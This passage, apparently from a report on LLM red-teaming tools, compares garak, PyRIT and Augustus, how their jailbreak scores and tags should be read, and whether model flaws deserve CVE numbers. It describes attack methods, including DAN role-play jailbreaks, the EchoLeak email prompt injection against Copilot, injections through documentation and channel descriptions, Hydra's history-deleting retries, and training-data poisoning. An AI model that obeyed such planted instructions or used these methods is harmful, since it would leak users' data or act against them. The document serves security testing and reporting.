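Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly argue from experience that benchmarks measure kinds of harm people have already defined, while new abilities can bring new kinds. To find out whether a model could help criminals, they jailbroke it and connected it to speech software. The result was an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation, which no existing set of prompts would have led them to build.

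garak itself makes comparison tempting, with its relative grades and its single number for a whole run, but its developers are open about the drawbacks. A note in garak's code reference calls the single number "lossy and difficult to make comparable". Its documentation adds that "no garak score is stable over time".

Ranking different companies' models is the weakest use of these results. Command R's place in the 2024 comparison depended on which tool was used, and a developer that trains on garak's prompts can rise in the ranking without making its model much safer.

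The case for a fixed set is stronger when a team compares two versions of its own system. The system's purpose and policy stay the same, so a failure that mattered last month still matters. Microsoft (2025) promotes this use in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. A Foundry service that applies PyRIT's attacks can run automatically during development to "catch regressions", meaning things that used to work and no longer do.

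An imperfect evaluator is less of a problem here. If it makes the same mistakes on both versions, the formula for the true rate gives

change in measured rate = (*d* − *f*) × change in true rate

With the earlier values of 63 and 5 per cent, the measured change is 58 per cent of the true change. If the measured rate falls from 23 to 11 per cent, the true rate has fallen from about 31 to 10 per cent. The measured rates understate the improvement but move in the right direction, as they will whenever the evaluator flags successful attacks more often than failed ones.

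The evaluator may not make the same mistakes on both versions, however. One of garak's detectors missed the "ANTI-DAN" answer because it required a colon after the name. If an update changes how a model punctuates, the success rate could fall even though the model is just as easy to jailbreak. Evidence on how common this is is mixed. Erez and colleagues found that the disagreement between their two model judges depended mostly on the type of attack and hardly on the target. In the 2024 comparison, garak's margin of error for context and continuation ranged from 13 points on GPT-4o to 26 on Command R. Two versions of one model are usually more alike than GPT-4o and Command R, but a new version may still word its refusals differently.

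A team that relies on such a comparison should use the same version of the tool and save the old answers. If a better evaluator becomes available, the team can then use it on both the old and new answers, and won't mistake the change of evaluator for a change in the model.

A rise in the success rate deserves quick attention, because attacks that used to fail now work. A fall is harder to interpret, since the developers may have fixed the weakness or just trained the model to recognise the prompts. Testers can find out which with little effort by rewording some of the prompts that used to succeed and running them again, without showing the new wording to the people who train the model.

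## Naming and reporting a language-model weakness

The finding for the vsftpd backdoor had a CVE number that any reader could look up. A chatbot jailbreak found with garak has no such number, so the tester can instead report the name of the probe, the share of answers that failed and a few category codes, which garak calls tags.

### One garak hit and its tags

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which a US non-profit runs, holds the results of a garak scan of LFM2-24B-A2B, a model from the company Liquid AI. One of the probes was `dan.Ablation_Dan_11_0`, which sends different combinations of parts of DAN 11.0, a role-play prompt that internet users wrote together. AVID (2026) gives the results of two detectors:

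| Detector | What it flags | Passed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| `dan.DAN` | The marker "[DAN]" in the answer | 4 of 127 | 123 (96.9%) |
| `mitigation.MitigationBypass` | An answer without a refusal or safety message | 10 of 127 | 117 (92.1%) |

If both detectors checked the same answers, at least six contained both the marker and a refusal. Neither detector checks whether an answer was harmful. AVID also prints a score of 3.1 beside the first result. The score is the percentage of answers that passed, so lower is worse, but a reader used to CVSS could mistake 3.1 for a minor problem.

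garak's latest documentation lists eight tags for this probe. Some name techniques from *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), an interview study of people who attack language models. These four show how different the underlying lists are:

| Tag | List | What the list classifies |
|---|---|---|
| `owasp:llm01` | OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Risks in applications built on language models. LLM01 is prompt injection |
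| `avid-effect:security:S0403` | AVID's taxonomy | Effects of a failure, under security, ethics or performance. S0403 is "Adversarial Example" |
| `euai:robustness:adversarial` | EU AI Act | Legal requirements, here robustness against attack |
| `demon:Fictionalizing:Roleplaying:DAN_and_target_persona` | *Summon a Demon and Bind It* | Attackers' techniques |

The AVID tag has three parts, which AVID's *Schema* calls the namespace (the list), the predicate (a broad category) and the value (a narrower one). Some garak tags concern ethics rather than security. The probe `lmrc.Bullying`, for example, has an AVID tag for toxicity, which comes under ethics.

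The OWASP and AVID tags don't identify the attack. In garak's stable documentation, all 19 probes in the `dan` family have both LLM01 and S0403. So does a probe in the `promptinject` family that tries to make the model produce a hateful phrase. If a report gives only "LLM01", the client can't tell which of these attacks worked.

Clients can also misread the EU AI Act tag. The Act's robustness requirement applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but garak attaches the tag to the probe regardless of what the target is used for. The tag is also missing from the stable documentation, so a client could see a new legal heading in next year's report because the tester updated garak, and mistake it for a new legal problem.

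The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) classifies the mistakes behind software flaws. garak tags some probes with CWE entries, but this probe has none. The closest entry is MITRE's *CWE-1427*, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", which covers products that put outside text into a prompt in a way that the model can't tell apart from the developer's instructions. The omission makes sense because a bare model doesn't assemble prompts. If the same attack worked on a finished application because of how it builds its prompts, the tester could add CWE-1427 by hand.

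**MITRE ATLAS** is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies. According to AVID, ATLAS covers intentional attacks, while AVID also records unintentional failures. NVIDIA does not name ATLAS as a source of garak's tags, so testers have to add ATLAS numbers themselves.

An ATLAS number can be more precise than an OWASP one. OWASP's LLM01 covers both instructions that a user types and instructions hidden in material the model reads, according to the summary by Praxen, a tool for checking AI agents. ATLAS gives hidden instructions a separate number, AML.T0051.001, which the web page *llm threat coverage atlas* lists beside LLM01. This matters to the client because a user who types an attack may affect only their own conversation, while a hidden instruction can make the application act against an innocent user.

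OWASP numbers also need a year, because LLM06 meant sensitive information disclosure in the 2023 list and means excessive agency in the 2025 one. garak's tag omits the year, but the rival scanner Giskard includes it in tags such as `owasp:llm-top-10-2025:LLM01`, listed in its *What the Scan Looks For*. OWASP also has a separate top ten for AI agents, numbered ASI01 to ASI10.

In place of a CVE number, then, a tester could write something like this:

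```
garak 0.18.0, probe dan.Ablation_Dan_11_0, detector dan.DAN
123 of 127 answers flagged (96.9%)
Target: [model or application, version, date]
OWASP LLM01:2025, AVID S0403
```

The first two lines matter most, because they let another tester repeat the attack and see whether the rate has changed. AVID's record of the LFM2 scan omits one of these details, the garak version. The only version number on it, 0.3.3, evidently refers to AVID's own format, since garak had passed 0.9 by the end of 2023.

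### Regrouping the same results

The tags also affect the headline results. garak normally groups its web report by probe family, but the `--taxonomy` option groups it by one of the outside lists. Derczynski and colleagues show a GPT-4 scan grouped under the OWASP headings and warn that other groupings lead to "different top level results and different concentrations of failure".

Suppose a model gets the worst grade, 1, on garak's `dan` probes and the best, 5, on its `promptinject` probes. A report grouped by probe family shows both grades. A report that groups the same answers by OWASP category puts both families under LLM01, the category for prompt injection. Because garak keeps the lowest grade in a group, the client sees a single 1 for prompt injection, and the 5 no longer appears at the top of the report.

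Derczynski and colleagues advise choosing a list that suits the target. A bank might prefer the OWASP headings because its security team already uses them. Anyone comparing two reports should check that both use the same grouping. Many reports will use garak's own grouping because testers have to request any other. The sample configuration in NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration*, for a product based on garak, leaves the taxonomy setting empty.

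Regrouping doesn't change garak's overall score for a run. garak calculates that score from its developers' ranking of probes into tiers. The top tier counts twice as much as the second, and lower tiers don't count.

### A flaw and a rate

Better tags would not turn a garak probe into the equivalent of a CVE, because the two identify different things:

| | CVE-2011-2523 | `dan.Ablation_Dan_11_0` |
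|---|---|---|
| What it identifies | A backdoor in certain copies of vsftpd 2.3.4 | A way of attacking any chat model |
| Result of a test | The backdoor is there or it isn't | A rate, such as 123 of 127 |
| Remedy | Replace the program | Retrain the model, filter its input or limit what the application can do |
| Evidence of a repair | The backdoor no longer works | A lower rate, which may never reach zero |

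The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) explain that a CVE number lets different parties be confident they are discussing the same vulnerability. The name of a garak probe identifies an attack in the same way. To identify a result, people also have to specify the model, the detector and the version of garak.

An AVID number identifies one test result, which may be a good one. The model in the DAN jailbreak record, LFM2-24B-A2B, also has a record, AVID-2026-R0583, showing that it resisted 167 of 168 attempts at `latentinjection.LatentWhois`, which hides instructions in other text (AVID, 2026). A client who saw that number in a report could assume that it meant a known vulnerability, as a CVE number would, and worry about a model that had done well on the test.

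### NVIDIA's case against CVEs for models

Some security researchers would like to give models CVE numbers anyway. In 2025, NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* set out the opposing argument. It proposes two tests for any suggested CVE:

1. Has the model failed at its intended task, inference, in a way that violates a security property? Inference means calculating an output from an input.
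2. Is the problem specific to this model, so that a number would help users find and fix it?

NVIDIA almost always answers no to both. In its view, a jailbroken model is still applying its parameters as trained, and the fault lies with the application that failed to detect or limit the hostile prompt. The same attacks work on models in general, so a CVE number for one model would give its users no new information. NVIDIA treats the theft of a model through repeated queries and the leaking of its training data in the same way. If opening a model file runs malicious code, the CVE belongs to the file format or the software that loaded it.

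NVIDIA compares jailbreaks to SQL injection, an attack in which a website passes a visitor's text to its database, which runs it as a command. The flaw is in the website, since the database works as designed.

NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberate poisoning. An attacker who tampers with the training data can plant a hidden trigger in a model, such as one that makes an image classifier mislabel any picture with a certain mark. People can track the specific poisoned file, and an identifying number would help users check whether they have it. The vsftpd backdoor was likewise limited to particular copies. Even for poisoning, NVIDIA thinks checking where files come from is often better.

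NVIDIA has an interest here because it publishes its own language models, and under its two tests it would rarely have to issue a CVE for one. But the position isn't purely self-serving, because NVIDIA also makes software for running models, and that software would still be fully subject to CVEs.

NVIDIA maintains garak and describes it as an "LLM vulnerability scanner", but by NVIDIA's own criteria, most of what garak finds in a bare model is not a vulnerability in the CVE sense. Such a finding is better treated as a reason to test the applications that use the model.

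The comparison with SQL injection is weaker than it looks, because developers have no equally reliable way to prevent prompt injection. A website can prevent SQL injection by sending the database its command and the visitor's text separately, but a language model receives everything as one stream of text. According to the software developer Simon Willison, models can't take account of where each piece of text came from (Willison, 2025). An application's developer can still limit the damage from a prompt injection.

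The second test also treats a matter of degree as a yes-or-no question. Nearly every model can be jailbroken, but in the Fujitsu researchers' 2024 comparison, garak's jailbreaks worked almost twice as often on one model as on another. A buyer would want to know that, so a published jailbreak success rate would be more useful than a CVE number, which would only show that the weakness exists.

The CVE Program takes a similar view to NVIDIA. Its AI working group drafted a playbook on when flaws in AI products should get CVE numbers, covering prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files. According to the *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, the group emphasised that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. This wording leaves room for exceptions, such as the one NVIDIA makes for poisoned weights.

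OpenAI (2025) has a stricter policy as a numbering authority. It excludes jailbreaks, false statements by a model and ways around its content rules, and asks people to report them through separate channels. OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers only to flaws in software that it distributes, not to flaws on its own servers. A serious security flaw in the ChatGPT service could therefore be reported and fixed without getting a CVE number.

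### The case for shared reports

The opposing case, for numbering jailbreaks, starts from gaps in how AI flaws are reported. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that flaw reporting for general-purpose AI lags far behind that in software security. It calls for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and a way to pass reports to everyone affected.

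AVID's records show why the last of these matters. They include about 50 jailbreaks that worked on models from more than one family or maker, many of them from 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI. A researcher who reported such a jailbreak to only one company would leave the others exposed. These jailbreaks are also a problem for NVIDIA's view that the application is at fault, since thousands of applications may use the same few models, and their developers can't all be expected to find each jailbreak separately.

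CVE-AI's *Introduction to the database Vulnerabilities and Exposures AI models* makes a similar case for a research group's catalogue of flaws in openly available models. Developers could learn what kinds of attack to prepare for, users could see what problems to expect from a particular model, and researchers could see which techniques work. In *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, the security company Palo Alto Networks agrees with NVIDIA that evasion attacks, which mislead a model with crafted inputs, don't fit the CVE system, but it wants to connect existing ways of sharing vulnerabilities with new efforts to catalogue AI risks.

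The two sides therefore disagree less than it seems. NVIDIA objects to CVE numbers for models, but a standard flaw report doesn't have to be a CVE record. It could give a failure rate, the prompts and a list of affected models, none of which fits easily into the CVE system, which is built around products and fixed versions. The harder problem is getting companies to accept such reports and act on them.

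### Prompt injections that have CVE numbers

When a prompt injection works because of how a product handles text, it can get a CVE number like any other software flaw. The best-known case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's emails and documents. Security researchers at Aim Labs published it in June 2025.

The attacker sends the victim an email containing disguised malicious instructions for Copilot. The user then only has to ask Copilot an ordinary question, because Copilot looks up relevant emails to answer it. To make retrieval more likely, the attacker repeats the instructions under headings that match many likely questions, such as guides to employee onboarding and leave of absence. If Copilot retrieves the email and follows the instructions, it takes the most sensitive information it can access and places it where the attacker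 can collect it.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Under OpenAI's policy, a similar flaw in an OpenAI service would generally not get a CVE number. So whether a prompt injection has a number depends partly on whose product it is in, and the lack of a number is only weak evidence that a service is safe.

AVID's *Database* lists other cases, including these:

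| CVE | Product | How the attacker's text gets in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32018 | Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent | Through documentation that the agent reads, which can make it write files |
| CVE-2026-24764 | OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent | Through the description of a Slack channel, which can lead to the attacker running code |
| CVE-2026-27001 | OpenClaw | Through the path of the folder in which the agent is working |

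Each entry identifies an opening where a particular product lets outside text into a prompt. The developers can close that opening in a new version, even though the underlying model remains as easy to mislead. These cases fit NVIDIA's argument well.

New CVEs for prompt injection keep appearing. GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists 19, the newest of which is CVE-2026-96893, a GitLab flaw from October 2026. GitLab fixed it in versions 19.2.8, 19.3.5 and 19.4.2, so a client can check for it by version number.

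Nineteen is tiny compared with the more than 318,000 CVEs that EPSS scores, but it is probably an undercount. A numbering authority can file a prompt injection under its result, such as running commands, instead of its cause. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) describes a system of AI agents built to find AI-related flaws among the CVEs of 2021 to 2025, which suggests that a simple search isn't enough. Some flaws have no CVE number, such as one that AVID lists, a prompt injection through file names in Amazon's code editor Kiro.

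The right reference for a flaw depends on who made the vulnerable part. If the bank bought its help desk from a software company, the tester should report a prompt injection to that company, which may assign a CVE number and warn its other customers. If the bank built the help desk itself, the flaw won't get a CVE number, just as a flaw in a custom ordering site wouldn't, so the tester has to rely on tags and a careful description. Giskard points out that the severity of a prompt injection depends on what the agent can reach, so the description should list the accounts, documents and tools the agent could reach.

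### What garak's export to AVID has produced

garak can convert its results into AVID's format with one command, `garak -r` followed by the name of the log file. garak was the first tool that AVID connected to its database, with the aim of filling it automatically. If people outside the project used the resulting records, AVID might become for language models what the CVE List is for software.

By mid-March 2026, AVID listed about 700 records for the year, and about 510 of them came from the garak export and covered just six models. The number is high because AVID gives each probe its own record, so one scan of one model produces about 88. Fifteen of these are for the `encoding` family alone, with separate records for Morse code, Braille, Base64 and other encodings. The number of records therefore depends more on how garak divides its probes than on how many weaknesses the models have. Buyers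 had a similar problem before CVE, when they couldn't compare the counts from different scanners.

Some of the text is also unreliable. The record for the DAN probe describes the `dan` family as evaluating "the performance of the DAN model", but DAN is a character in a prompt. Someone who knew garak is unlikely to have written that, so a program probably did, and nobody corrected it.

AVID distinguishes a report, which is one occurrence of a failure, from a vulnerability, which is a recurring kind of failure. Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID* that the database will add only reports for now, because people have not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. The term had become broad enough that the older vulnerability entries include Uber's self-driving cars running red lights and a warehouse robot puncturing a can of bear spray.

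There is little evidence that outsiders rely on the garak records. Majumdar also co-wrote the garak paper, so the link between the two projects is not an independent endorsement. The garak results arrived in a few large batches that covered nearly the same probes for each model. This looks more like AVID's organisers filling the database than testers around the world uploading their findings. The OECD lists AVID in its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, but a listing doesn't show that anybody uses the database.

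Software makers cite CVE numbers in their security advisories, and AVID cites them in its own records of flaws in AI products. Model developers don't appear to make a similar habit of citing AVID numbers. A tester can still use AVID to see how other models did on the same probe, provided that the garak version and settings match, but the records don't always include enough information to check this.

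## Who uses garak and PyRIT, and for what

AVID's records show that somebody has run garak, but not that anyone depends on the results. Model developers, other toolmakers, buyers and training companies could provide better evidence, depending on how they use the tool. A Linux distribution can offer garak even if none of its users run it. A company can also run garak with its own prompts, so garak's built-in list sets the scope of the company's tests only if the company accepts that list.

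### Model developers

NVIDIA has the most reason to publish garak scores, since it uses the tool on its own models. It writes in its frontier risk assessment that it stores all relevant data from risk evaluation in its model cards, the fact sheets that developers publish with their models.

Even so, published garak scores are hard to find. The model card for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super 120B A12B* gives scores for handling very long texts and for translation, among other abilities. The card for a newer NVIDIA model, *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning*, has scores for following instructions, browsing the web and writing code. The Super card also names the software that produced most of its scores and links to the settings, so other people can repeat the tests. A useful garak score would need the same detail: the version, the probes, the detectors and the number of answers per prompt.

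NVIDIA's statements are good evidence that it uses garak internally. NVIDIA doesn't say in them which probes it runs or what result would delay a release, so outsiders can't tell whether garak's default list of probes determines what NVIDIA tests for.

NVIDIA uses other tests alongside garak. Its *Safety for Agentic AI*, a recipe for companies that build AI agents, uses garak to test security. For content safety it uses two published datasets, Nemotron Content Safety Dataset V2 and WildGuardMix, although garak also has probes for toxic content. At least one NVIDIA model card lists the Nemotron dataset and an internal dataset for its safety tests. Outsiders can't inspect an internal dataset, but it is less likely than garak's public prompts to end up in a model's training data.

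The next steps in the recipe are to train the model further on datasets that NVIDIA selected and to add a filter called NeMo Guardrails. A company that follows the recipe therefore gets the test, the training data and the filter all from NVIDIA. If the garak score improves afterwards, a test from another source would be a sensible check.

The evidence about other leading developers is indirect. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind worked on the adaptive attacks in the study by Nasr and colleagues. People who develop adaptive attacks are unlikely to be satisfied with a default scan, though their employers may still run one as a first check.

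Microsoft's red team uses PyRIT but sets the scope of its testing itself, choosing objectives to suit each product.

### Products that run garak

Derczynski and colleagues write on the project's website that many companies have built successful products on garak. The clearest examples come from NVIDIA itself and from Red Hat, which sells Linux and AI software to businesses.

NVIDIA's NeMo Auditor uses garak for testing, according to NVIDIA's *View Probes and Other Plugins*. NVIDIA's *Probe Reference* marks some probes as defaults. One default, `exploitation.SQLInjectionEcho`, tries to make the target repeat a database command. A related probe that tries to insert a hostile command into a database query, `exploitation.SQLInjectionSystem`, is not a default. A client who accepts the defaults therefore uses a preset selection of garak probes, perhaps without having heard of garak.

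The sample configuration in NVIDIA's *Auditing a Local NIM in Docker* is much narrower. These are its main settings:

```
"probe_spec": "probes.dan.DanInTheWild,grandma"
"detector_spec": "auto"
"extended_detectors": false
"eval_threshold": 0.5
```

The first line limits the run to jailbreaks, using one DAN probe and the `grandma` family. The second lets garak choose the detectors, and the third turns off the additional ones. The last sets the detector score at which an answer counts as a failure. The sample is fine for learning the product, but a user who changed only the model name would get a report with nothing on prompt injection or data leaks. Anyone judging a NeMo Auditor report should ask for these four lines from its configuration.

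Red Hat's *Building trust through AI red teaming* describes a custom test harness that uses garak to try to jailbreak models. The harness is a "technology preview" in Red Hat AI 3.4, so customers can try it before it becomes a full part of the product. A separate component, SDG Hub, generates test data for different categories of harm. The harness uses garak to help deliver the attacks, but much of their subject matter can come from SDG Hub or the customer.

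This is fairly strong evidence that garak is useful outside NVIDIA, although the two companies are commercial partners. Red Hat also promises that a team can start the whole process with one call, without deep security expertise in each component. That will bring testing to companies that would otherwise skip it, but users without that expertise are the least likely to notice that a default doesn't suit their application.

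The software project TrustyAI connects garak to Llama Stack, a set of building blocks for AI applications, and can run it on Red Hat's OpenShift AI. Under the heading "Compliance", TrustyAI offers tests based on the OWASP Top 10 and AVID's taxonomy. garak's contents probably have more influence on these tests than on Red Hat's harness. If the tests rely on garak's tags, garak's developers decide what "tested against the OWASP Top 10" means, because they choose which probes carry an OWASP number.

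Calling these results "compliance" overstates them, because the OWASP list names kinds of risk but sets no standard for passing. If a model passes every probe tagged LLM01, a client should take that to mean only that it resisted some prompt injections.

Customers on Red Hat's platform can also choose a rival product, AI Red Team, from the network company F5. It draws on F5's own, continuously updated database of attack prompts.

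### Augustus, a second version of garak

The security company Praetorian has rewritten garak's design in the programming language Go, as a tool called Augustus. Praetorian's *Introducing Augustus* describes the tool as a "reimplementation inspired by garak" that runs faster and comes as a single file. Augustus doesn't run garak, but many of its tests have the same names as garak's.

garak's project page names 26 probe families. The July 2026 documentation for *Augustus* (2026) lists packages of probes with the same names for 19 of them, or 73 per cent, ignoring differences in punctuation:

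| In Augustus? | garak's families, in alphabetical order |
|---|---|
| Yes (19) | `ansiescape`, `dan`, `divergence`, `donotanswer`, `exploitation`, `goat`, `grandma`, `latentinjection`, `leakreplay`, `lmrc`, `malwaregen`, `misleading`, `packagehallucination`, `phrasing`, `promptinject`, `realtoxicityprompts`, `snowball`, `tap`, `web_injection` |
| No probe package of that name (7) | `agent_breaker`, `audio`, `encoding`, `fitd`, `propile`, `sysprompt_extraction`, `visual_jailbreak` |

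The full overlap is larger, because garak has families that its project page doesn't mention, and two of these, `glitch` and `continuation`, have counterparts in Augustus. Some of the seven gaps are also partly due to differences in naming. For example, Augustus can encode prompts with a buff and has probes that use images.

Augustus and garak also resemble each other in individual tests. Both have a probe called `dan.Dan_11_0` and a detector called `dan.DAN`. Augustus's developers also have "equivalence tests" that compare its Go code with garak's Python code, so they evidently meant the two to behave alike. This is the best evidence that people outside NVIDIA use garak's names as identifiers.

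Probes with the same name can still give different results, since either project can change its prompts or detectors without the other. A high score can also mean opposite things in the two tools. In an example from Augustus's documentation, `dan.Dan_11_0` scores 0.85 and is labelled `VULN`, for vulnerable. In garak's summary, a score of 85 per cent would mean that the target passed 85 per cent of the time. A reader who knows one tool could mistake a bad result from the other for a good one.

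Augustus has also moved beyond garak's list, with probes for poisoned documents, for attacks that spread from one agent to another, and for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools. Hydra, one of Augustus's multi-turn attacks, responds to a refusal by deleting that exchange from the conversation and trying a different approach, so the target's next prompt comes with no record of the failed attempt.

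Hydra can delete parts of the conversation history only if the tester's side controls it, as is often the case when a program calls a bare model. A bank's help desk would probably keep the history on its own server, where Hydra couldn't delete anything. Augustus has a setting that turns the deletions off for such targets. A success rate from the bare model could therefore overstate how well Hydra would work on the help desk.

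Praetorian sells security testing, and its client platform now includes the scanner, according to the company's *Augustus*. A companion program, Julius, first identifies which AI services a client is running, much as Nmap identifies services on a network. Because the platform includes the scanner, a client can receive findings under garak's probe names even if nobody used garak in the test. Outsiders cannot see how many clients receive such findings, or whether Praetorian's testers keep to the built-in list.

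### Microsoft's service based on PyRIT

PyRIT's main offshoot is the AI Red Teaming Agent, a service in Microsoft's Foundry platform. It combines PyRIT's attacks with Foundry's evaluators and reports an attack success rate, according to Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*.

The scan starts with harmful requests that Microsoft has prepared for Foundry, such as a question about robbing a bank. PyRIT disguises them, for example by reversing the letters, and a Foundry evaluator judges whether the answers count as successful attacks. A "PyRIT success rate" from this service could therefore be based on different requests and a different judge than one from PyRIT's own scanner.

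The service entered public preview in April 2025. Microsoft charges customers based on how much they use the evaluators (Microsoft, 2025), so larger scans cost more. This gives customers a reason to limit the number of attacks.

According to Microsoft, by November 2025 the service offered more than 20 attack strategies and could test agents as well as models. But it was still a preview, and a July 2025 copy of Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent locally (preview)* had advised against using it for production workloads, so it was a poor basis for a formal requirement at that stage.

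A worked example on a Microsoft community site shows how much the set-up can affect the result. The author scanned an application that answers questions from documents, using three different models:

| Model | Where it ran | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | Microsoft's Azure cloud | 0% |
| llama3.1:8b | Ollama | 2% |
| hermes3:3b | Ollama | 12.5% |

Azure applies a content filter to both prompts and answers, and the filter stopped many of the attacks before the model could fail. The author expected gpt-4o-mini to score zero without the filter too, but the scan didn't test that. Including the filter in the test makes sense for a company that will use the application on Azure. Comparing the models themselves would require running all three without filters or with the same one.

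Microsoft makes both PyRIT and Foundry, so Foundry's use of PyRIT shows that the tool works well enough for its own maker to build on, but not that the rest of the industry has settled on it. The Cloud Security Alliance's hands-on assessment is better evidence of outside interest. The Alliance counts PyRIT's logging and its fit with automated software releases among its strengths. But the Alliance tried out PyRIT to find its gaps, which isn't the same as adopting it as a standard.

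### Guidance and buyers

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists garak in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The entry reuses the summary from the paper by Derczynski and colleagues. The listing helps people find garak but doesn't oblige anyone to use it. There is no good evidence that any law or regulator requires either garak or PyRIT.

So far, toolmakers have mostly followed published guidance. garak and TrustyAI, for example, sort their tests under OWASP's headings. This makes it convenient for testers to show a client that a test relates to OWASP's list, but it doesn't make the tools part of the guidance.

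The card-payment rules made penetration tests compulsory without prescribing Nmap or Metasploit, but testers used those tools anyway. Rules for language models could have the same effect. If a regulator required "adversarial testing" without specifying how to do it, a garak or PyRIT scan would be among the cheapest ways to comply.

A buyer who wrote "tested with garak" into a contract would be asking for very little, because a supplier could truthfully make that claim after running the two-part sample for NeMo Auditor. By contrast, the 2004 US order requiring CVE identifiers was easy to check, because a product either used them or didn't. Requiring garak also wouldn't make suppliers' results comparable, since Brokman and colleagues found that scores depend heavily on the set-up. A better clause would specify the application to be tested, the minimum set of attacks and the buyer's right to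 see the full log.

### Toolkits and training

BlackArch, a Linux distribution for penetration testers, includes garak in its "ai" category, which has ten packages. Some of these programs test AI, while others, such as a coding agent without its safety instructions, use AI to attack other things.

Kali Linux matters more because OffSec trains people on it. An April 2026 copy of the *Kali Tools* page shows Nmap and Metasploit near the top and doesn't show garak or PyRIT. The page doesn't list every package, so Kali could still include either one.

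Two of Kali Linux's 2026 releases added new tools, but none for testing language models. Version 2026.1 added eight (Kali Linux, 2026), which PT Security's *8 new tools in Kali Linux 2026.1* (2026) lists by name. One, MetasploitMCP, lets AI agents operate Metasploit. Version 2026.3, released in October, added six more, including a port scanner and a web crawler, according to *Kali Linux 2026.3 s novými nástroji* (Fikar, 2026).

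Parrot, a rival distribution, created an AI category in version 7, starting with Hexstrike AI, and its developers planned to add more tools that work through MCP. TechSpot's *ParrotOS* quotes them as saying they also want to include tools for testing the security of prompts. Distributions seem to be adopting AI to attack ordinary systems faster than they are adopting tools for attacking AI.

Leaving garak out of a distribution is only a small obstacle, since anyone with Python can install it with one command. A course could also add garak to its own build of Kali. *Kali Linux 2026.3 ships kernel 7.1.5* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that users can now build Kali with the container programs Docker and Podman. The default collection mostly affects which tools a beginner finds without looking for them.

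An exam rule like OffSec's limit on Metasploit would be much stronger evidence that garak or PyRIT is a de facto standard than its availability as a package. It is unclear whether any certificate in AI red teaming requires or restricts either tool.

### Rival tools and private methods

Testers have many alternatives to garak and PyRIT. Augustus's comparison table includes garak and promptfoo as competitors, and lists 119 plugins, 36 attack strategies and connections to more than 80 model providers for promptfoo. The UK AI Security Institute publishes an evaluation framework called Inspect. HarmBench and JailbreakBench offer fixed sets of harmful requests so researchers can compare defences on the same material.

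Future AGI's *Open Source LLM Red Team Frameworks Compared 2026* sorts these tools in a common way, describing PyRIT as software that generates attacks during the test, garak as a library of fixed probes, and HarmBench as a benchmark. On this view, they do different jobs, and a team that picks only one will miss whole classes of failure. Future AGI sells a product for use on top of these tools, so it benefits if customers run several. The advice is still reasonable, but the categories are becoming less useful as garak and PyRIT grow more alike.

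Penetration testers may instead want a tool they can start using quickly. *LLMHaxor Update*, from the security company TrustedSec, describes a tool that one of the company's testers built on Burp Suite, a program for intercepting and changing web traffic. The tester wanted to log in to a client's application, copy a few lines from the browser's request and start sending attacks at once, with little software to install. In commercial work, the model is commonly behind a login page and the tester has only a few days.

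garak and Augustus can both attack web addresses, and Augustus can send its traffic through Burp Suite for inspection. But a tester who already knows Burp Suite has a familiar place to start. For applications built on language models, the established web tools may be harder to displace than any other AI scanner.

Individual attack methods have spread more widely than any one tool. TAP is in garak, PyRIT and Augustus. Crescendo is in PyRIT and Augustus, and GOAT is in garak and Augustus. Each comes from a published paper, which any toolmaker can follow. Datasets spread in the same way. Both garak and Augustus have probes based on the Do-Not-Answer question set.

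A method's name is therefore becoming a common but imprecise reference. Augustus's Crescendo attack, for example, stops after ten turns by default. "The model resisted Crescendo" means little unless the report specifies the number of turns, the attacking model and the judge.

### Why stars and downloads prove little

In February 2026 garak had 6,938 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to AppSec Santa. Augustus had 253 in July, when it was only about five months old, according to SourcePulse's *augustus*. The gap suggests that far more people have heard of garak than of Augustus, but it doesn't show how many use either one. A star is a one-click bookmark, so people can star a program they never install, and someone who uses garak through NeMo Auditor has no reason to star it.

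Download counts don't measure how many people use garak. A company that sets up a fresh machine for every nightly scan may download it 365 times a year to test a single application, while another company may download it once and share the copy among a hundred testers.

The number of contributors is somewhat better evidence, because contributing takes work. AppSec Santa counted 71 contributors to garak, which began in 2023. Metasploit, which is more than 20 years old, had 66 in 2025 alone. These counts suggest that garak has a real community, but a smaller one than Metasploit's.

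### The five signs

| Sign | garak | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|
| Other people use its identifiers | Yes, to some extent. Augustus reuses the names of families, probes and detectors, PyRIT has a scenario called `garak.encoding`, and AVID's records give probe names | No clear case outside Microsoft |
| Testers take its default scope as the scope | Possible in NeMo Auditor and TrustyAI, but nobody has published figures on how many users keep the defaults | Weak. Foundry's service uses PyRIT's attacks with its own requests |
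| Other tools read its output | AVID imports its results, but one of garak's authors helps to run AVID. Red Hat and TrustyAI run garak inside their own software | Foundry's service builds on PyRIT, but both come from Microsoft |
| Courses and exams teach it | BlackArch packages it. No confirmed exam rule | No confirmed exam rule |
| Buyers or auditors ask for it | The OECD lists it, and NVIDIA uses it on its own models. No confirmed requirement | The Cloud Security Alliance has assessed it. No confirmed requirement |
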